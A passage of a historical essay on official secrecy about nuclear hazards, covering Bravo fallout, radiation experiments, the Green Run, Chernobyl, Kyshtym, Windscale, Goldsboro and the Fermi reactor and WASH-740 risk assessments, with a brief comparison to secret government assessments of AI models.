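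Ash had also fallen on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, which was 80 to 90 miles from the explosion. The boat reached its home port in mid-March with a sick crew, and Japanese newspapers publicized their illness. One of the men died within six months. Mazuzan and Walker think he most likely died of hepatitis from a blood transfusion he received as treatment, so the fallout probably killed him indirectly. Without the boat, the Commission's version might have gone unchallenged for much longer.

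Lewis Strauss, by now chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, described fallout in general terms at a White House press conference at the end of March. His staff later prepared a fuller account, and he pressed for early publication. Other officials objected, especially Secretary of State John Foster Dulles, and the Commission did not publish the account, *The Effects of High-Yield Nuclear Explosions*, until 15 February 1955, almost a year after the test. Some of its contents had been classified until then.

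The Atomic Energy Commission's report said the Bravo test had contaminated a cigar-shaped area stretching about 220 miles downwind and up to 40 miles wide. Over about 7,000 square miles, people might have needed prompt evacuation or shelter to survive. In a belt 140 miles long, the radiation would have seriously threatened the lives of nearly everyone who took no precautions. The report also advised that the basement of an ordinary house would cut radiation to about a tenth of the outdoor level, and a storm cellar under three feet of earth would cut it to about one part in 5,000.

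The Commission had a legitimate secret to protect, since outside scientists did work out much about Bravo's design from ash on the *Lucky Dragon*. But it could publish the size of the danger area without revealing the chemistry of the ash, as it did in its own report. Much of the secret was already public, because Ralph Lapp, a physicist and freelance writer, had published an accurate estimate of the fallout pattern using Japanese data and a speech by Willard Libby, the chemist on the Commission.

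The report was much less candid about people whom fallout had already reached. It gave radiation measurements from several parts of Rongelap Atoll, including "only 150 roentgens" in the south, but didn't mention that the islanders lived there or that they had fallen ill. The roentgen is an older unit, about the same as a rem for these purposes, and by the Commission's own figures, 100 in a short time could cause radiation sickness. The report didn't mention the *Lucky Dragon* either. It claimed that the hazard in Nevada had been "successfully confined" to the test site, less than two years after officials had told a town more than a hundred miles away to stay indoors. It named radioactive iodine as one of the two main internal hazards, but gave a national average exposure and didn't mention milk.

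### What nobody knew about small doses

The Commission's defenders had a better argument about the low doses that reached most Americans. Scientists agreed that large doses killed, but they didn't know whether small doses caused a correspondingly small number of cancers or were harmless below some threshold. An official who said fallout was harmless might therefore have been repeating a respectable opinion.

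Inherited damage was less in doubt. Experiments with fruit flies had shown that even small amounts of radiation could cause mutations. By 1948 the National Committee on Radiation Protection, the independent body whose limits the Commission followed, had replaced the term "tolerance dose" with "maximum permissible dose" because it didn't think any amount of radiation could be certified as safe. In 1956 a National Academy of Sciences study, which Strauss had requested, concluded that exposure from fallout so far was small compared with exposure from X-rays and natural radiation, but that all exposure was genetically harmful.

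In 1957 a congressional subcommittee under Chet Holifield, a California Democrat, held public hearings on fallout. Witnesses disagreed about the threshold for cancer and about whether fallout from the upper atmosphere came down evenly over the globe. Several praised the Atomic Energy Commission for publishing data and for funding scientists without telling them what to find. Others objected to how it interpreted the results. The physicist Ralph Lapp cited one spokesman's claim that fallout would have to increase "by a million" to do harm, and another's claim that the tests did not have "the slightest possible effect" on humans. The geneticist A. H. Sturtevant pointed out that a tiny risk to each person could still mean many victims in a population of millions, and that people could not choose to avoid fallout as they could driving or swimming.

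Libby replied that the Commission had published all its significant information on fallout except some facts about intelligence and weapon design, though security rules had sometimes delayed publication. He called the hazards "relatively small" and said that whether they were tolerable was a political and social question. That was fair, but it meant the public needed an honest account of the range of expert opinion. Mazuzan and Walker conclude that the Commission published a great deal of valuable data but damaged its credibility by "consistently placing the most benign interpretation" on it. Holifield was harsher in a magazine article, accusing the Commission of having a party line to "play it down".

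The hearings did inform people. The parent committee distributed about 20,000 copies of the transcripts within two years. Public opinion had changed even before the hearings began. Only 17 percent of Americans polled in April 1955 knew what fallout from a hydrogen bomb was, but 52 percent considered it a real danger in May 1957.

### The dispute of 1959

Two years later, another dispute arose over what the government was withholding about how long debris stayed in the stratosphere. The Commission had estimated seven years. In a classified letter of 19 February 1959, General Herbert Loper of the Defense Department told the congressional committee on atomic energy that new findings indicated about two years, and that more strontium-90 lay on the surface in the United States than anywhere else. Strontium-90 behaves like calcium and collects in bone. Libby replied, also in a classified letter,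 that the same data suggested four years, and he questioned the claim about the United States.

Senator Clinton Anderson, who chaired the committee, was furious. He had both letters partly declassified and released them in March. He accused the Defense Department and the Commission of suppressing information, and wanted to know why Libby had recently given a speech about high fallout from Soviet tests without mentioning Loper's figures. Libby said the figures were still secret at the time, and that he didn't agree with them.

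The government gave two reasons for the secrecy. In *Statement by the President Concerning Disclosure of Information on Fallout*, Eisenhower (1959) said that the original report described operational techniques relevant to national security, and that its conclusions were preliminary and open to different interpretations. He added that, to his knowledge, nobody had suppressed anything. The first reason justified withholding the techniques, but officials were able to remove those from the report when Anderson asked. The second reason is weaker, because officials could have labelled the conclusions as preliminary, and the Commission had kept using its own uncertain estimate in public.

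Libby also argued that the difference in timing mattered little. He was partly right about strontium-90, which decays so slowly that about 85 percent remains after seven years, compared with 95 percent after two. But many other fission products decay faster, so more of their radioactivity reaches the ground when fallout descends quickly. Faster fallout also leaves less time to stop testing before the strontium reaches the food supply. Readings in milk and wheat were already rising that spring. In August Eisenhower set up a Federal Radiation Council under the health secretary, which reduced the Commission's role in judging the risks of its own tests.

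### Britain and the Soviet Union

The British government told its citizens less about the hydrogen bomb than the American government did. In 1955 a secret group under William Strath, a senior Cabinet Office official, studied what would happen if ten hydrogen bombs hit the country. It estimated that they would kill about 12 million people and seriously injure another 4 million, nearly a third of the population. The government kept the Strath Report secret until 2002. It did publish the general conclusion in a 1957 defence white paper, which stated that there was no adequate protection against a nuclear attack. British voters therefore knew that the outlook was terrible, but they argued about shelters and deterrence without knowing how many people the government expected to die.

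A decade later Peter Watkins made *The War Game*, a BBC film showing the aftermath of a nuclear attack on Kent. The BBC's chairman, Lord Normanbrook, had headed the Cabinet Office when Strath reported. He wrote to his successor there that broadcasting the film might significantly affect public attitudes to nuclear deterrence, and the BBC screened it privately for senior officials. In November 1965 the BBC announced that it would not broadcast the film, saying it was too horrifying for television.

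Historians disagree about how much the government pressed the BBC not to broadcast *The War Game*. The BBC said the decision was its own, and there were legitimate reasons to worry that the film would frighten people watching alone. But a letter from Lord Normanbrook, the BBC's chairman, shows that he was also considering how it would affect support for government policy. The suppression was only partial. Cinemas showed the film from 1966 and it won an Academy Award, but the BBC did not broadcast it until 1985.

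Soviet officials went much further in hiding the harm. From 1949 they tested nuclear weapons at a site near Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, with villages downwind. Local people could see the flashes and feel the ground shake, but officials kept the radiation doses secret from them. In August 1956 fallout from one test reached the industrial city of Ust-Kamenogorsk and put hundreds of people in hospital with radiation sickness.

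The following year the authorities opened a clinic in Semipalatinsk to study the effects. They called it Anti-Brucellosis Dispensary No. 4, after an infection people catch from livestock, which was a plausible cover in a herding region. Over the next three decades its doctors examined thousands of villagers and compared them with people from less contaminated places. They sent classified findings to Moscow and did not tell the patients what they were looking for. American downwinders could at least ask the Commission for its fallout records and accuse it of lying, while the villagers didn't know that anyone was keeping such records about them. The clinic operated under its false name until 1991, the year the test site closed.

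## Secrets kept for security and secrets kept to avoid blame

American officials also gave fallout research false names, though on a smaller scale than the clinic in Semipalatinsk. Researchers who measured fallout in animals' milk and people's urine downwind of bomb tests called their work "nutritional studies", according to Deseret News' *Fear of Suits, Bad Publicity Fueled Secrecy* (1994).

Officials may hide work on catastrophic technologies to keep it from an enemy, a court or the voters, and a "Secret" stamp doesn't show which. The best evidence of their reasons is what they wrote to one another when they didn't expect outsiders to read it.

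### How the Advisory Committee got the files

Much of this evidence became public because, in November 1993, the Albuquerque Tribune published an investigation of an experiment in which doctors had injected hospital patients with plutonium. Two months later President Clinton appointed a panel of fourteen private citizens, most of them experts in fields such as medicine, ethics, history and law. He ordered federal agencies to give the panel any relevant document, secret or not.

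The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments reported in its *Executive Summary and Guide to Final Report* (1995) that relevant records were hard to find. Officials had forgotten many of them, which often sat in collections with no obvious connection to experiments on people, and some collections had been lost or destroyed. The Committee and agency staff still went through hundreds of thousands of documents. Agencies declassified about 7,000 for the inquiry, according to the Department of Energy's *Building Public Trust*.

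The Committee identified nearly 4,000 government-sponsored radiation experiments on people between 1944 and 1974. Most used small amounts of radioactive tracers that probably hurt nobody, and most were not secret. But doctors commonly used patients as subjects without their knowledge or consent. The government also secretly released radioactive material into the environment several hundred times for research. The releases whose doses were later estimated are unlikely, on their own, to have directly harmed the public. Uranium miners fared much worse, with at least several hundred dying of lung cancer. The government was studying the miners but did not require ventilation or adequately warn them.

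Based on "the information that is available", the Committee judged that the radiation had probably done less damage than the secrecy and dishonesty that followed. AIP's *Panel Releases Report on Human Radiation Experiments* (1995) quotes this conclusion. The Committee had found only fragmentary information about most of the experiments. Clinton apologized when he received the report in October 1995, and some families later received payments.

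### Lawsuits and the plutonium injections

In April 1947 Colonel O. G. Haywood wrote to the head of the Atomic Energy Commission's declassification branch that no document should be released if it mentioned medical experiments on humans and "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits". Officials were to classify these documents "secret". The Advisory Committee's *ACHRE Report* cites this as a decision to keep experiments secret without expressly invoking national security.

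Between 1945 and 1947, doctors injected 18 patients with plutonium to learn how the body distributes and excretes it. The government needed this information to protect bomb workers, but the patients could expect no benefit. In December 1946 Hymer Friedell, a senior Manhattan Project doctor, recommended declassifying a report on two of the patients because he thought it would reveal nothing beyond what the rules already allowed.

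The Commission took over the nuclear programme in January and soon reversed his recommendation. In February a declassification officer wrote that the public would react badly to the report's "coldly scientific manner", and that the government was open to "a devastating lawsuit" unless someone had obtained the proper legal papers. In July two research directors at Argonne National Laboratory said that releasing the report would not harm the national interest, but the Commission refused again. Data from a fuller report in 1950 became the basis for widely used plutonium safety procedures, yet the Advisory Committee found that the public could not get that report until 1971.

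Until at least April 1949, the Atomic Energy Commission's public relations and insurance staff reviewed medical papers before release. In one case an insurance official worried that a paper "might arouse some claim consciousness on the part of former employees", though he did not think publication would do unjustifiable harm. Albert Holland, the acting medical adviser, went further in September 1947. In a document quoted by the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, he proposed classifying as Confidential any paper that gave information about "known medical or public health hazards", which would have made danger to people a ground for secrecy in itself.

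### Fear of what the public would think

Officials often said that ordinary people would misunderstand radiation. Between 1949 and 1952, the Army tested weapons designed to scatter radioactive material, releasing about 13,000 curies of radioactive tantalum in the Utah desert. A memo prepared for President Truman called the risk negligible but warned that people might react badly "because of the lack of a true understanding of radiological hazards".

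This was a reasonable worry in 1949, but it was also a reason to explain the hazards. Joseph Hamilton, who chaired the tests' safety panel and strongly supported the weapons, and the Army's Chemical Corps both proposed a public announcement because they feared that uranium prospectors with Geiger counters would find the site anyway. Their superiors refused. Yet that October the Commission responded to a similar fear by publishing a pamphlet on radioactive waste to calm "possible latent hysteria".

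Officials sometimes kept information secret because they feared people would understand it. When a study showed that the radiation limits for government employees had been too lax, officials tried to keep it secret because of its possible "shattering effect on the morale of the employees". In December 1948 the manager at Oak Ridge recommended telling departing workers if they had exceeded the daily limits. The Commission's advisers rejected this and suggested telling them how carefully the Commission protected its employees, according to The Harvard Crimson's *U.S. Failed to Reveal Radiation Hazards*, which drew on a Senate staff investigation. Workers who knew they had been overexposed could have seen a doctor or sued.

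Public relations also shaped Project Sunshine, a study of how much strontium-90 from fallout was building up in human bones. Its planners wanted samples from several parts of the United States and from South America, England and Japan. They recruited collectors through personal contacts and told some of them that the project was measuring natural radium. The head of the Commission's biology division used this cover story when he asked the Rockefeller Foundation for help getting South American bones. *In 1950's U.S. Collected Human Tissue to Monitor Atomic Tests* (1995) reported that researchers gathered more than 1,500 samples, including some from stillborn babies, without permission from next of kin.

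J. Laurence Kulp, who worked on the project at Columbia University, told the Committee in 1995 that as far as he could remember, his group had obtained its samples legally. He also said the work had provided the scientific basis for the treaty banning atmospheric nuclear tests. Neither point explains why the project had a cover story. The Committee found clear evidence that officials had considered public relations, but little written at the time about national security, and surviving participants struggled to reconstruct a security reason.

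In an unusually frank letter on 16 February 1955, Willard Libby, acting chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, told Congress about a planned survey of radioactivity in Pacific sea life. The Commission had published its delayed account of the Bravo fallout the day before. Libby said the survey itself involved no Restricted Data, although the results would. The Commission had classified the survey "Secret" partly to avoid reviving Japanese fears about contaminated fish, and partly because "unfriendly interests" could use it to embarrass the United States.

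### The Green Run

The Green Run had a much better security justification. After the United States learned in September 1949 that the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb, the Air Force wanted to find Soviet plutonium plants and estimate their output from the gases they gave off. To practise, it needed a large release from an American plant.

Hanford, in Washington State, made plutonium by irradiating uranium fuel and then dissolving it. Workers normally let the fuel cool for 90 to 100 days, so that most of its iodine-131 decayed, and used scrubbers to catch much of the rest. On 3 December 1949 they dissolved fuel that had cooled for only 16 days, with the scrubbers off. About 8,000 curies of iodine-131 went up the stack. The weather was worse than the planners had specified, and the plume hung over the area for days. Radioactivity on some vegetation reached 400 times the level then considered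 safe for livestock over the long term.

The government told nobody outside it about the Green Run, and information about the release stayed classified until 1986. The Advisory Committee concluded that the health effects were quite limited, and the Green Run released only about an eightieth as much iodine as Hanford had released between 1944 and 1947. But the limited harm was partly luck, because the planners didn't yet know about the danger from contaminated milk. Even Hanford's manager, who called the risk "negligible", reported that his safety staff would resist a repeat.

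In discussing the case, the Committee distinguished between hiding the existence of a risk, its purpose and the technical means. It found the need to keep the purpose secret hard to dispute, since the Soviet Union could have taken countermeasures if it had known how the Americans planned to detect its plants. Officials could have told people to stay indoors without mentioning any of that. The Committee did not feel equipped to decide whether even such a warning would have revealed too much.

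### Secret rules about secrets

The public couldn't check these decisions against the rules, because officials kept important rules secret as well. The Commission said publicly that it limited secrecy to what national security required, but its internal reasons for secrecy also included public relations and legal liability. The Advisory Committee found that early classification guidelines included an instruction to protect the government's "prestige".

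The Commission kept secret a rule that would have helped patients. In 1947 its general manager, Carroll Wilson, wrote letters setting conditions for experiments on people. Researchers needed a reasonable hope of benefiting the patient and, by November, the patient's "informed consent in writing". Few researchers seem to have received these requirements, but the Commission used them to decide which past experiments it could declassify. Any that had not met the conditions had to stay secret. All 17 plutonium injections carried out before the letters met neither condition. The Commission therefore had more reason to hide an experiment the further it fell short of these standards.

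A presidential order in 1951 limited classification to national security information, but officials found informal ways to restrict other information. That year the Air Force's surgeon general sent colleagues some findings on radiation exposure and advised them that the findings were not classified but "should not be given general publicity".

### How much is overclassified

The *Report of the Commission on Protecting and Reducing Government Secrecy* (1997) examined the whole American secrecy system, of which human radiation research was a small part. Congress had created the bipartisan commission, and Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan chaired it. The report's chapter *Rethinking Classification* concluded that officials still classified more than national security required, although the number of new classification decisions had fallen to its lowest since counting began in 1979. Officials considered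 the benefits of classifying a document without giving equal weight to the drawbacks. Protecting classified information cost the government and industry more than $5.6 billion in 1995, and the commission thought the system did a poor job of both guarding secrets and releasing them.

Nobody knows how much secrecy is unnecessary. In 1970 a Defense Department task force suggested that perhaps 90 percent of classified technical information could be released, as Goitein (2023) told the Senate. Thomas Kean, who chaired the commission on the September 11 attacks, said that three quarters of the classified material he had read should not have been classified, according to the National Security Archive (2016). But Government Executive's *Agencies criticized for overclassifying information* (2004) reported that he had said half. These estimates deserve some weight because they come from people who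 had read a great deal of secret material, but they are impressions rather than measurements.

Official statistics count classification decisions but don't show how many were mistaken. infoDOCKET's *National Archives Information Security Oversight Office Releases Annual Report to the President* (2017) reports that officials made 39,240 original decisions to classify information in the 2016 fiscal year, and about 55.2 million derivative ones, which repeat an existing marking. It also reports that agencies reviewed about 102 million pages for declassification that year and released 43 percent of them. Many secrets become harmless with age, so the release rate doesn't measure how many pages were wrongly classified. In May 2026 the Public Interest Declassification Board (2026), a federal advisory body, told Congress that its work over the past year had centred partly on structural reform of classification.

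Much overclassification is unrelated to hiding wrongdoing. The National Security Archive's *Secrecy vs. Disclosure* (2013) describes a 1976 CIA study which found that some offices classified reports highly for the added status. One office routinely added codeword material so that a fast in-house press would print the report the same day. But the Army marked its 2004 report on the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib "Secret", which the Center for American Progress' *9/11 Commission Puts Spotlight on Secrecy* called an apparent violation of the rule against classifying information to conceal lawbreaking.

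### Telling a reason from a pretext

An outsider who suspects that security is a pretext for keeping a secret can start by asking who already knows it. In 1953 the Atomic Energy Commission denied to members of the public that it experimented on people, while its isotopes division advertised the success of research on human subjects. Any foreign scientist who read the scientific journals already knew about the experiments, so the denial could mislead only Americans who didn't read the journals. But this test can go wrong, because official confirmation sometimes gives an enemy more information than a rumour does, as it did in the *Progressive* case.

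It also helps to ask what an enemy would gain from each part of the secret. This test counts against withholding the plutonium report, since the government's own reviewers had found nothing in it worth protecting, but it supports secrecy about the purpose of the Green Run. Libby's letter is harder to judge because an enemy could have used the survey for propaganda. But if embarrassment counts as an enemy's gain, almost any official failure qualifies as a security secret. The present rules only partly prevent this. They ban classifying information to prevent embarrassment, but they still count harm to foreign relations as damage, and alarming Japan would have caused some.

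Information may also stay secret after the reason for secrecy has gone. In 1945 the scientists who advised Groves on declassification expected the national interest to favour releasing most secrets within years, not decades. The Green Run stayed secret for more than 35 years. But such a delay is weak evidence that the secret was first kept in bad faith, since officials often leave old secrets classified because nobody has asked them to review them.

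Applying any of these tests requires facts that outsiders usually lack. Judges can demand those facts but may choose not to. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the Supreme Court let the Air Force withhold an accident report without the justices having read it. The Advisory Committee could apply such tests because a president had opened the files after about half a century. It recommended that an independent panel of experts and citizens with security clearances approve any secret release of hazardous substances beforehand. It also recommended requiring informed consent from all human subjects of classified research, with no exceptions.

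The officials' best defence is that their motives were mixed. In 1954 Hanford's manager warned that parts of the Columbia River might have to be closed to fishing because of contamination. Colleagues worried about the public reaction, but they also worried that contamination figures would let the Soviet Union work out how much plutonium Hanford made. Some officials may also have sincerely believed that bad publicity endangered the country, because it could stop a weapons programme they considered vital.

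The Committee accepted that some secrecy was warranted, and even that public reaction could be a legitimate security concern when a programme was vital to the nation. But it insisted on a high standard of need, because voters are supposed to decide whether a programme is worth its risks. When motives are mixed, one can ask how much secrecy security alone would have justified. At Hanford, security could justify withholding the measurements, but it was a poor reason to wait many years before giving any warning to people who ate fish from the river.

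## Hidden accidents, withheld risk studies and what they cost in safety

Keeping a danger secret can also make it worse. Engineers make reactors and bombs safer largely by studying earlier failures, and they can't study failures hidden from them. The explosion at the Chernobyl power station in Soviet Ukraine on 26 April 1986 is an unusually well-documented case, although secrecy was only part of what went wrong there.

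### The emergency shutdown at Chernobyl

A reactor's control rods absorb neutrons, the particles that sustain the chain reaction. Operators pull rods out to raise the power and push them in to lower it. In an emergency they push them all in at once, but at Chernobyl this could briefly raise the power instead.

INSAG-7, *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), written by safety advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) after new Soviet evidence came out, gives the fullest explanation of this flaw. Chernobyl's Soviet-designed RBMK reactors used graphite to slow the neutrons and boiling water to carry away the heat. Most control rods had a length of graphite below the absorber. When the absorber was withdrawn, the graphite kept water out of the space it had left, because water absorbs more neutrons than graphite does. When operators pulled a rod all the way out, the graphite sat in the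 middle of the seven-metre core, with 1.25 metres of water above and below it. When the rod started down again, the graphite pushed out the lower column of water. For a few seconds, the bottom of the core absorbed fewer neutrons, and the reaction there sped up. The absorber took much longer to arrive, since a rod needed 18 seconds to go all the way in.

This hardly mattered if many rods were already partly inserted. It mattered a great deal if nearly all of them started from the top.

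A second flaw made the first more dangerous. The cooling water absorbed neutrons, so whenever some of the water turned to steam, the reaction sped up and produced more heat and more steam. Other effects held this in check during normal operation, but not at low power with few control rods in the core.

On the night of the accident, the operators were testing whether a turbine could keep the cooling pumps running as it slowed down after a power failure. The reactor's output had dropped to 30 megawatts of heat, about 1 percent of full power, and they withdrew nearly all the control rods to raise it. They then began the test at 200 megawatts instead of the planned 700. Someone triggered the emergency shutdown, and the power shot up and destroyed the reactor. Nobody knows for certain what started the surge, but the IAEA advisers concluded that inserting the rods during the shutdown had probably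 been a decisive factor.

### Two warnings

On 30 November 1975 a fuel channel failed in a reactor of the same type at Leningrad, releasing radioactivity. Officials blamed a manufacturing defect. But according to a Soviet inquiry that the IAEA reprinted, a commission set up after the accident understood that the design was at fault, and in 1976 it recommended work on a faster emergency shutdown. Nobody told those running the other RBMK plants the real cause.

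Staff at Chernobyl and elsewhere did get a new rule that they had to shut the reactor down if the core held the equivalent of fewer than 15 control rods. According to Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, they thought the rule was meant to keep power evenly spread through a very large core. They didn't know that below this limit their emergency shutdown system could speed up the reaction. Later research showed that with the equivalent of only seven rods, it would do so for its first eight seconds. The operators also couldn't easily check the number, because the computer that calculated it was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes.

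In late 1983, engineers measured the effect directly while starting up two new RBMK reactors, one at Ignalina in Lithuania and the other at Chernobyl, the fourth reactor there, which later exploded. The chief designer told the other RBMK plants about the finding and said he would limit how many rods operators could withdraw completely. He never imposed the limit, and the matter was apparently forgotten. Many people seem to have assumed that the dangerous conditions would never arise.

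The Ignalina warning therefore complicates any claim that secrecy caused the accident, because the designers circulated it and nobody acted. The IAEA advisers mainly blamed the reactor's physical characteristics and design, but also poor safety analysis, weak communication and an ineffective regulator. They thought a competent independent review would surely have exposed the flaws. Until 1984 the Soviet nuclear safety regulator was a division of the ministry responsible for designing the reactor and building the country's nuclear weapons. Secrecy probably did the most damage by excluding outsiders who might have read the 1983 finding and pressed for action.

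The operators made serious mistakes too. They changed the test on the spot when they couldn't reach the planned power, and they broke the rule about the number of rods. Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer in charge that night, defended them in a reply to the advisers, published in Nuclear Engineering International. He argued that a reactor that could explode under unavoidable operating conditions shouldn't have been running at all, whether or not anyone had explained the danger to the operators. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but he was right that warning operators is a poor substitute for improving the rods. The designers knew how to make better rods, and they announced their main technical fixes less than a month and a half after the explosion.

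In August 1986, Soviet experts presented their account of the Chernobyl accident at a meeting in Vienna, in a working document marked "not for publication", the State Committee for Using the Atomic Energy of USSR's *The Accident at the Chernobyl AES and Its Consequences* (1986). They blamed an improbable series of violations by the operators. They also admitted some design weaknesses, and the Los Angeles Times' *Chernobyl Design Flaws Made Accident Worse, Soviet Report Concedes* described the one that made the reactor's power climb rapidly when steam replaced water. But the Soviet experts left out the control rods' role in the power surge. Foreign analysts found it hard to reproduce the surge from the steam effect alone and suggested the rods as another cause. Soviet experts acknowledged the rods' effect in 1987. The IAEA's advisers, who had accepted the Soviet version in their first report,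 did not correct it until 1992.

The Soviet government was also slow to tell its own citizens about the accident. It made its first public announcement on the evening of 28 April, nearly three days after the explosion and after Swedish monitors had detected the fallout. Meanwhile, children drank milk containing iodine-131, and thousands of people exposed as children later developed thyroid cancer, though most survived it.

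### Kyshtym, Windscale and Goldsboro

The Soviet government had hidden an earlier disaster for more than thirty years. On 29 September 1957, a tank of liquid waste exploded at Mayak, a plutonium plant in the Urals, after its cooling failed and the waste dried out and heated up. The explosion released about 20 million curies of radioactivity, a tenth of which drifted over a strip of land roughly 300 kilometres long. Over the next two years the authorities moved more than 10,000 people, generally without telling them why. The accident is named after the nearby town of Kyshtym because the plant's own town did not appear on public maps.

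The CIA had reports of the accident by about 1960 and did not publicize them. Zhores Medvedev, a Soviet biologist living in exile, described it in a British magazine in 1976, and the head of Britain's Atomic Energy Authority dismissed the story as rubbish. The following year the CIA had to release some of its files under the Freedom of Information Act, and they supported Medvedev's account. Critics suspected that the agency had wanted to protect the American nuclear industry. They may be right, but the CIA could have kept quiet without that motive, because intelligence agencies seldom reveal what they know about a rival's weapons plants.

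Western engineers could have used this information, because Hanford, the plant behind the Green Run, also kept highly radioactive liquid in tanks. Yet Western scientists had to reconstruct the accident about twenty years later, from Soviet papers that described contaminated lakes and animals but omitted the source of the contamination. Moscow did not acknowledge the explosion until 1989.

Eleven days after Kyshtym, on 10 October 1957, workers at Windscale in north-west England discovered that one of their two plutonium reactors was on fire. Graphite stores energy when neutrons bombard it, so operators had to heat the core from time to time to release it. During one of these heatings, some of the fuel overheated and burned. The instruments were in the wrong places to measure the hottest part of the core. The workers put the fire out with water the next day. Because of iodine in the milk, the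 authorities soon banned milk sales from about 200 square miles of farmland, a much better response than families in Nevada and Utah got.

The British government was less open about the causes. Sir William Penney, who had led the development of the British bomb, finished an inquiry in about two weeks. He found poor instruments, inadequate instructions and muddled responsibilities, as well as mistakes by staff. Harold Macmillan, the prime minister, privately thought the report honest. But he was asking Washington to change the Atomic Energy Act so the two countries could share weapons information again, and he feared Congress would refuse if it read Penney's findings. He published a shorter account that put more of the blame on staff's errors of judgement. Congress changed the law in 1958, and the full report came out in January 1988.

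Macmillan had a real national interest in withholding the report, and doing so did not stop officials from learning from it. They never restarted either reactor, and Parliament created a nuclear inspectorate in 1959. But the secrecy damaged the reputations of the workers, some of whom had risked their lives fighting the fire. Macmillan also kept evidence about British competence from the American legislators deciding whether to trust Britain with nuclear secrets.

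The worst known American nuclear bomb accident happened over a town, so the government could hardly hide it. On 24 January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up near Goldsboro, North Carolina, killing three of its eight crew and dropping two hydrogen bombs, each about 250 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Newspapers reported the crash, and the Air Force assured the public that there had been no danger of a nuclear explosion. But one bomb had gone through most of the steps needed to arm it. In 1969 Parker Jones, who supervised nuclear weapons safety at Sandia, the laboratory that engineered much of the weapons' hardware, wrote that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe. The journalist Eric Schlosser obtained Jones's memo under FOIA, and the *Guardian* published it in September 2013.

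The physicist Ralph Lapp had written in 1962 that five of the bomb's six safety devices had failed, so the near miss was never a deep secret, but his readers couldn't check his account. Engineers at the laboratories studied such accidents and designed much safer bombs during the 1970s. They then spent years urging the armed services to modify or retire the older ones, which stayed in use partly because replacing them was expensive. Voters who might have supported the engineers knew little about the dispute.

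### The Fermi reactor

Officials can also withhold a judgement about the risk of an accident that hasn't happened. This is the closest nuclear precedent for a secret government assessment of an AI model, because in both cases officials withhold an expert opinion from the people at risk, rather than news of an event.

In January 1956 a group of companies led by Detroit Edison applied to build a reactor at Lagoona Beach, Michigan, between Detroit and Toledo. The reactor, named after Enrico Fermi, would use liquid sodium as a coolant and produce more nuclear fuel than it consumed. Two months earlier, part of the core of a much smaller experimental reactor of this kind had melted during a test in Idaho.

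On 6 June the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the Atomic Energy Commission's panel of outside experts, wrote that there was too little information to give assurance that the reactor could run at Lagoona Beach "without public hazard". It gave no odds or casualty figures. Its members wanted proof that rising temperatures would slow the reaction, and that the building could contain an accident in which the fuel melted and collected into a new critical mass. They could not say whether research would settle these points by the time the company hoped to start the reactor. Harvey Brooks, a Harvard physicist and one of the panel's more optimistic members, still warned that with such a new technology there were likely to be "serious surprises which were not anticipated by the designers."

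In Mazuzan and Walker's account, Commissioner Thomas Murray read the letter's conclusions to a congressional subcommittee in late June, partly to argue for more research money. Senator Anderson then asked for the whole letter. The other commissioners said it was internal advice on a pending decision, and that advisers would be less independent if their views became public. Kenneth Fields, the general manager, worried companies would doubt the agency could keep their applications confidential. Harold Price, who ran licensing, thought people would misread the letter if they read it on its own. The commissioners eventually sent Anderson a copy and asked him to keep it confidential, but he sent it back. Fields also refused to give it to the governor of Michigan, whose citizens would live beside the reactor.

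These were ordinary bureaucratic reasons, and some were good. Experts do write more freely when they don't expect to see their words in a newspaper. But none of these reasons concerned national security, and the commissioners could have protected their advisers' frankness by publishing a version after the discussions with the company ended. Instead, on 1 August they voted three to one to allow construction, on condition that the company prove the reactor safe before running it. Harold Vance, who voted in favour, acknowledged that the Commission would not ordinarily issue a permit before it was satisfied about safety, but he thought waiting might delay an important programme. The company still had to meet the condition, but officials find it much harder to say no once a company has spent years building a reactor.

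Three trade unions challenged the permit and lost in the Supreme Court in 1961. Murray's disclosure had a more lasting effect, leading Congress in 1957 to require the Commission to publish the panel's reports on reactor applications and to hold hearings. The Fermi reactor started up in 1963. In October 1966 a loose piece of metal, which the designers had added late as a safety measure, blocked the flow of sodium, and some of the fuel melted. No dangerous amount of radioactivity escaped.

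### The update of WASH-740

The Commission had voluntarily published an earlier and more frightening assessment. WASH-740, a 1957 study by scientists at Brookhaven National Laboratory, estimated that the worst reactor accident could kill 3,400 people, injure 43,000 and cause $7 billion in property damage. The scientists guessed that the chance of a major accident was between one in 100,000 and one in a billion per reactor each year. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act, under which the government provided $500 million of accident insurance on top of $60 million from private companies. If total losses exceeded that amount, victims would have to ask Congress for more.

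The Act covered only reactors licensed by August 1967. In 1964, Chet Holifield asked the Commission to update the study so that the facts would be ready before Congress debated an extension. *Containing the Atom* (Walker 1992), a history written for the nuclear regulator, shows how this casual request put the Commission in a difficult position.

New reactors would be five to ten times as large as the one in the 1957 study. The Brookhaven scientists now calculated that if every safety system failed and the building had a large hole in it, an accident could kill up to 45,000 people, cause $17 billion in damage and contaminate an area the size of Pennsylvania. They soon decided to leave out the deaths, which they considered too uncertain and too likely to cause an emotional reaction.

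The Commission hoped that a low probability would make these figures less alarming. It hired the Planning Research Corporation, whose analysts had about 1,500 reactor-years of experience to draw on. They were 95 percent confident that the chance of a catastrophe was no more than one in 500 per reactor-year. The limit was this high mostly because there was so little operating experience. If the true chance were one in 500, 1,500 reactor-years would pass without a catastrophe only about 5 percent of the time. The data could therefore rule out a higher chance, but they couldn't show whether the true chance was far lower, as the analysts judged it to be.

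The Commission could have made the consequences look smaller by assuming that the safety systems worked. But under that assumption, hardly any radioactivity would leave the site, and Congress might have asked why the industry needed government insurance. Clifford Beck, who led the project for the Commission, suggested publishing a short summary without numbers and a technical report months later. Industry representatives saw the drafts and urged him not to publish the results. Commissioner John Palfrey disagreed at first. He pointed out that the Commission was treating the risk as "small enough to impose on large populations" but too large for the companies to bear.

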